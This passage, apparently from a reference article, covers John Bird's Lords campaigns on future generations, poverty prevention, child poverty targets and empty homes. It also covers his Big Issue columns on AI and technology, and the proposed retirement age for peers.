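The Big Issue nevertheless saw the bill's influence in the government's levelling up white paper of February 2022, which the magazine said made the wellbeing of young people and future generations central. But the government had promised the white paper for its own reasons, and it adopted none of the bill's mechanisms.

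### Today for Tomorrow and the parliamentary group

Bird knew he needed pressure from outside Parliament. In 2020 he told peers that he wanted to build a movement large enough to bring the government along, and in 2021 he promised to go around the country "stirring the people up". About 100 organisations supported the campaign for the bill, which was called Today for Tomorrow. Carnegie UK's *Today for Tomorrow* (2024) presented the bill as a way to build on what Wales and Scotland were already doing.

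Bird found it difficult to campaign for people who did not yet exist. When a new MP asked what the bill would do for a constituent who came to her in desperation, he answered, "Nothing". He then asked her to imagine that her predecessors had dealt with the constituent's problem before it arose.

Some accounts of the campaign's support cite 70 MPs, and others cite more than 600 election candidates. The figures do not conflict, because they cover different groups. Most candidates lose and never get a vote in the Commons, so the number of MPs is the better guide to the bill's chances, and 70 is little more than a tenth of the 650 MPs.

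Bird also co-chaired the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations, an informal group of MPs and peers with no formal powers or public funding. It began with students at Cambridge and the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies dangers that could end or permanently damage human civilisation. At the bill's third reading, Bird called the group's work on it "sterling".

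Speakers in the 2020 debate shared this concern with catastrophe. Lord Rees of Ludlow, the astronomer who co-founded the Cambridge centre, called for "cathedral thinking", after the medieval builders of Ely Cathedral, who knew they would not live to see it finished. Labour's Lord Howarth of Newport cited the philosopher Toby Ord on man-made threats to humanity's survival. The 2021 bill required ministers to report on unlikely but disastrous risks as well as familiar ones.

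Bird came to the subject through homelessness and the Cambridge group through concern about the survival of civilisation, but they could support the same bill because both thought governments neglect harms that will arrive after the next election. The group closed in March 2024 and returned in November 2025.

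## Poverty prevention bills and Bird's remarks on AI

The Future Generations Bill would have applied to almost everything the government does. In 2024 Bird began to concentrate on poverty alone and asked for one part of government to take charge of preventing it. He had already proposed a poverty prevention unit, which Baroness Buscombe, a Conservative work and pensions minister, said was unnecessary, according to Big Issue.

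Bird complains that about eight departments share responsibility for poverty. Benefits, housing, schools, health and prisons each have a different minister, and he told the Lords in a debate on child poverty that this produces a scattergun approach, Big Issue reported. The division also gives ministers less incentive to spend on prevention. A housing minister who pays to keep a teenager off the streets may never see the saving, because it may come years later in the prisons budget.

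### The Ministry for Poverty Prevention Bill

Bird introduced the first version of the bill in March 2024, but it fell with that summer's general election. He reintroduced it on 29 January 2025, telling peers that he worked in "what is called the poverty industry", as Hansard's *First Reading* (2025) records. The new version added a system for reporting government spending on poverty, which is not in the long title of the 2024 bill (UK Parliament's *Ministry for Poverty Prevention Bill [HL]*).

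The 2025 bill had six clauses, compared with 44 in the redrafted Future Generations Bill. It would have given the prime minister six months to create the ministry. Prime ministers can usually merge or close departments as they please, but only an Act of Parliament could have abolished this one.

Within a year of the bill becoming law, and every year after that, the new secretary of state would have had to set poverty reduction targets "which the Government must meet". Each target needed a deadline and a way of measuring progress, and both Houses had to approve it. A report on whether the government was meeting its targets was due within two years, then one every year. The bill did not define poverty, so ministers could have chosen a measure that suited them if Parliament agreed. It also set no penalty for missing a target.

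The UK Parliament's *Ministry for Poverty Prevention Bill [HL]* would have required the government to report each item of poverty-related spending under one of four categories: preventing poverty, emergency support, helping people to cope with long-term poverty, and ending or "curing" it. Bird called this system PECC, for preventative, emergency, coping and cure.

When a family falls behind on the rent, a hotel room after an eviction is emergency support, and years of housing benefit help the family to cope. Training that gets a parent into a better job might count as a cure. A grant that clears the arrears before the eviction is harder to classify, because it prevents homelessness but does not prevent poverty if the family is already poor.

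Official labels for spending can also be misleading. The week before Bird introduced the bill, the Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised councils for spending their Homelessness Prevention Grants, worth £440 million in 2024-25, on temporary accommodation that was often unsuitable. The bill called for the government to classify spending by its purpose, so the grants might have counted as prevention even while councils used them for emergencies, unless the ministry had checked how the money was spent.

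The bill's larger weakness was that it took no powers or budgets from existing departments. If eight of them already dealt with poverty, the new ministry could have become the ninth. The targets would have bound the whole government, but the new secretary of state would still have had to persuade colleagues to change their policies on benefits, schools or housing.

Bird told Big Issue that the bill did not have "a snowball in hell's chance" of being adopted by the government, and that he was campaigning for a move away from "firefighting". He argued that teachers, doctors and police officers have to deal with the results of poverty but are not trained to get rid of it. He thought Labour's strategies on homelessness and child poverty were in the spirit of prevention but too narrow.

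The bill went no further than its first reading, according to Westminster Brief's *Ministry for Poverty Prevention Bill [HL]*. Peers do not debate a bill at that stage, so no minister had to answer it there.

### Can a target bind a government?

Bird also proposed an amendment to the government's Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill that would have required present and future governments to set statutory targets for reducing child poverty. The government opposed it in June 2025, arguing that such targets are not "an effective means of binding government" to a particular policy, Big Issue reported.

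Recent history partly supports the government. The Child Poverty Act 2010 set targets for 2020, and a Conservative government scrapped them in 2016. But ministers needed a vote in Parliament to do that, whereas they can drop a promise in a strategy document without one.

Bird's side pointed to Scotland, which has a statutory target of cutting child poverty to 10%. Relative child poverty there has fallen by 12% since 2018, while the rates in England and Wales have risen. The comparison is encouraging but does not isolate the effect of the target. Since 2021 the Scottish government has also paid many low-income families a weekly sum for each child, which itself reduces poverty, though the target may have helped bring about these payments.

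In October 2025 more than 60 celebrities, campaigners and charities, including Barnardo's and the actor Emilia Clarke, signed an open letter backing Bird's efforts. The government then published a child poverty strategy without a numerical target. Bird tabled his amendment again in January 2026, with support from the Labour peer Baroness Lister and the Bishop of Leicester, and said he was "gifting the government a chance" to put its strategy right.

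### From a ministry to a commissioner

On 23 November 2026, Bird wrote in *Labour has got behind poverty prevention so should support my bill* (2026) that he would introduce a new private member's bill that week for a poverty prevention commissioner. Whether he did so is unconfirmed, and the bill's wording and the commissioner's powers are unclear.

Bird still wants somebody "in charge of preventing poverty", and he repeated his complaint about the eight departments. But he is now asking for less, if "commissioner" has its usual meaning. A commissioner, such as the one for future generations in Wales, generally examines and advises public bodies but does not run them. The government could create the post without reorganising Whitehall, which may make the proposal easier to accept.

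A secretary of state can argue for money in cabinet but has to defend the government's decisions in public, whereas an independent commissioner can criticise those decisions freely but has no vote on them. If Bird's commissioner has the usual powers, the eight departments would keep their share of the work and the commissioner could criticise them. This might improve coordination, but it would not put one person in charge.

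Bird was optimistic because of the Budget of 28 October 2026, the first under John Healey as chancellor and Andy Burnham as prime minister. Healey promised protected funding for prevention. Bird took this as a sign that the government had accepted his principle and should now support his bill. He welcomed the promise but warned that somebody had to monitor what became of it.

The idea behind the pot is that governments protect spending they count separately. Departments already have separate limits for day-to-day spending and for capital, such as buildings. The Institute for Government, a think tank, notes that this split helped governments track capital spending and increase long-term investment. Demos and the Health Foundation proposed a third category for prevention, so that ministers could not quietly divert the money to emergencies.

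Bird's bills had also asked the government to count preventive spending separately, and his column suggested that Big Issue deserved some credit for its clear thinking. The Institute for Government has at least as good a claim, since it said in *Protecting spending on prevention could be transformational* (2026) that Healey had adopted one of its key recommendations. Healey's plan goes further than the 2025 bill in one respect, since Bird's four categories would have shown how much was spent on prevention without protecting any of it.

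The pot's effect on poverty will depend on what spending it covers. The government has given itself a year to decide what counts as prevention, and departments will not learn their budgets until the Spending Review in 2027. The National Centre for Creative Health's *What the October 2026 Budget means for creative health* (2026) lists candidates including healthier habits, secure housing, better transport, mentoring for young people at risk of crime and preparation for national crises. The centre, which promotes the arts as a way to improve health, is urging its supporters to argue for a share of the pot.

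The Budget contained very little new money for health or communities, so ministers could fill much of the pot by relabelling existing spending as prevention. The best argument for Bird's commissioner is that somebody independent could object to this, or to most of the pot going to causes that have little to do with poverty.

### Empty homes

Bird applied the same reasoning to housing in 2026. In June he proposed an amendment on empty homes to the government's Social Housing Bill and told the Lords he was concerned that ministers had no specific strategy for such homes, as Geraghty reports in *Labour urged to act on empty homes in Social Housing Bill* (2026). On 17 September he led a debate calling for a national plan to fill England's more than 309,000 long-term empty homes.

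Bird called these homes "a completely wasted resource" and said The Big Issue had been involved in the empty homes movement from its early days. Filling them would house people and get rid of waste. Their number equals about a fifth of the 1.5 million homes Labour promised to build under Keir Starmer. But some would need expensive repairs and others are in places where few homeless people live, so the total overstates how many could help. The government had already rejected the call for a strategy when Geraghty described the debate in *Big Issue founder urges government to create empty homes plan* (2026).

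### What Bird has written about AI

Bird has written about AI in his Big Issue columns but has not made it one of his causes in Parliament. He co-chaired the parliamentary group on future generations, which grew out of concern about catastrophic risks, but his own remarks on AI are less specific and mostly about human nature.

Bird's Big Issue column *Why we should rename artificial intelligence to 'unnatural intelligence'* dates from spring 2024 or later, because it mentions Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*. Most of it is about subjects other than AI. Bird argues that human life was artificial long before AI, and counts the class system, slums and billionaires' fortunes among the things people have invented. He is most alarmed by mobile phones, which he compares to a drug and blames for damaging children, though he accepts that they can help people who use them in moderation.

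Bird writes that AI will make an unnatural world more unnatural. He expects that people will one day produce babies without egg or sperm. He sees no world leadership able to control what is coming, and says people are in trouble if they do not gain control of their "galloping artificiality".

Bird seems to use "control" to mean that people should restrain their inventions and those who make money from them. His column proposes a new name for AI but no new rules. He does not discuss AI systems escaping their makers' control, which was the subject of a Lords debate in January 2026. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, led the debate and asked the government to prevent the development of superintelligent AI in the UK and to seek an international ban, according to Hansard (2026).

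Bird is more hopeful in an undated New Year column for Big Issue, *AI might show the way, but only humanity can save us*. He compares AI to a plastic duck because both are extensions of human thinking, but says nobody builds a duck that might attack them in the bath. He fears AI's use as a weapon, and expects the arms and entertainment industries to shape it more than science does.

Bird hopes that future "humanoids" without gender, race or inherited grief might solve the problems that human greed has left unsolved, including poverty and climate change, though they might equally keep people in zoos. He admits that he is being "rather fanciful", and he does not resolve a difficulty in his argument. If AI is an extension of its makers, and the market drives its development, it could inherit the greed he hopes it will escape.

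He ends by wondering whether people could develop the "intellectual, cultural and social tools" to solve these problems without AI. Although he sits in the House of Lords, he does not trust political parties or parliamentary democracy to do it alone, and he calls on communities to unite behind social change. He made the same appeal when he tried to build a movement for the Future Generations Bill.

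Bird returned to the subject of phones in *What a train journey told me about our relationship with technology* (July 2026), which describes a crowded journey home from Parliament. The men around him barely made room before going back to their screens. As in his earlier columns, he worries about people losing touch with one another.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, did not list Bird among its supporters in May 2026. More than 100 parliamentarians backed its *Campaign Statement*, including Lord Alton, who had nominated Bird for the Lords, and Lord Moylan, who had called Bird's Future Generations Bill anti-democratic. Bird's absence does not show that he opposes regulation, because members of either House have to ask to join the list.

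### A retirement age for peers

Bird turned 80 in January 2026. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to make peers retire at the end of the Parliament in which they turn 80. Under that rule, he would have to leave the Lords at the next general election, due by August 2029.

The rule had not taken effect by October 2026. That month Baroness Smith of Llanfaes, a Plaid Cymru peer and, at 30, the youngest member of the Lords, told Mortimer (2026), in *The Plaid Cymru Baroness Holding Burnham’s Feet to the Fire*, that membership was still "a job for life". She had introduced a bill to overhaul the chamber and abolish her role in it. Burnham also wants to move away from a fully appointed House, and Bird could lose his seat under that reform whatever his age.
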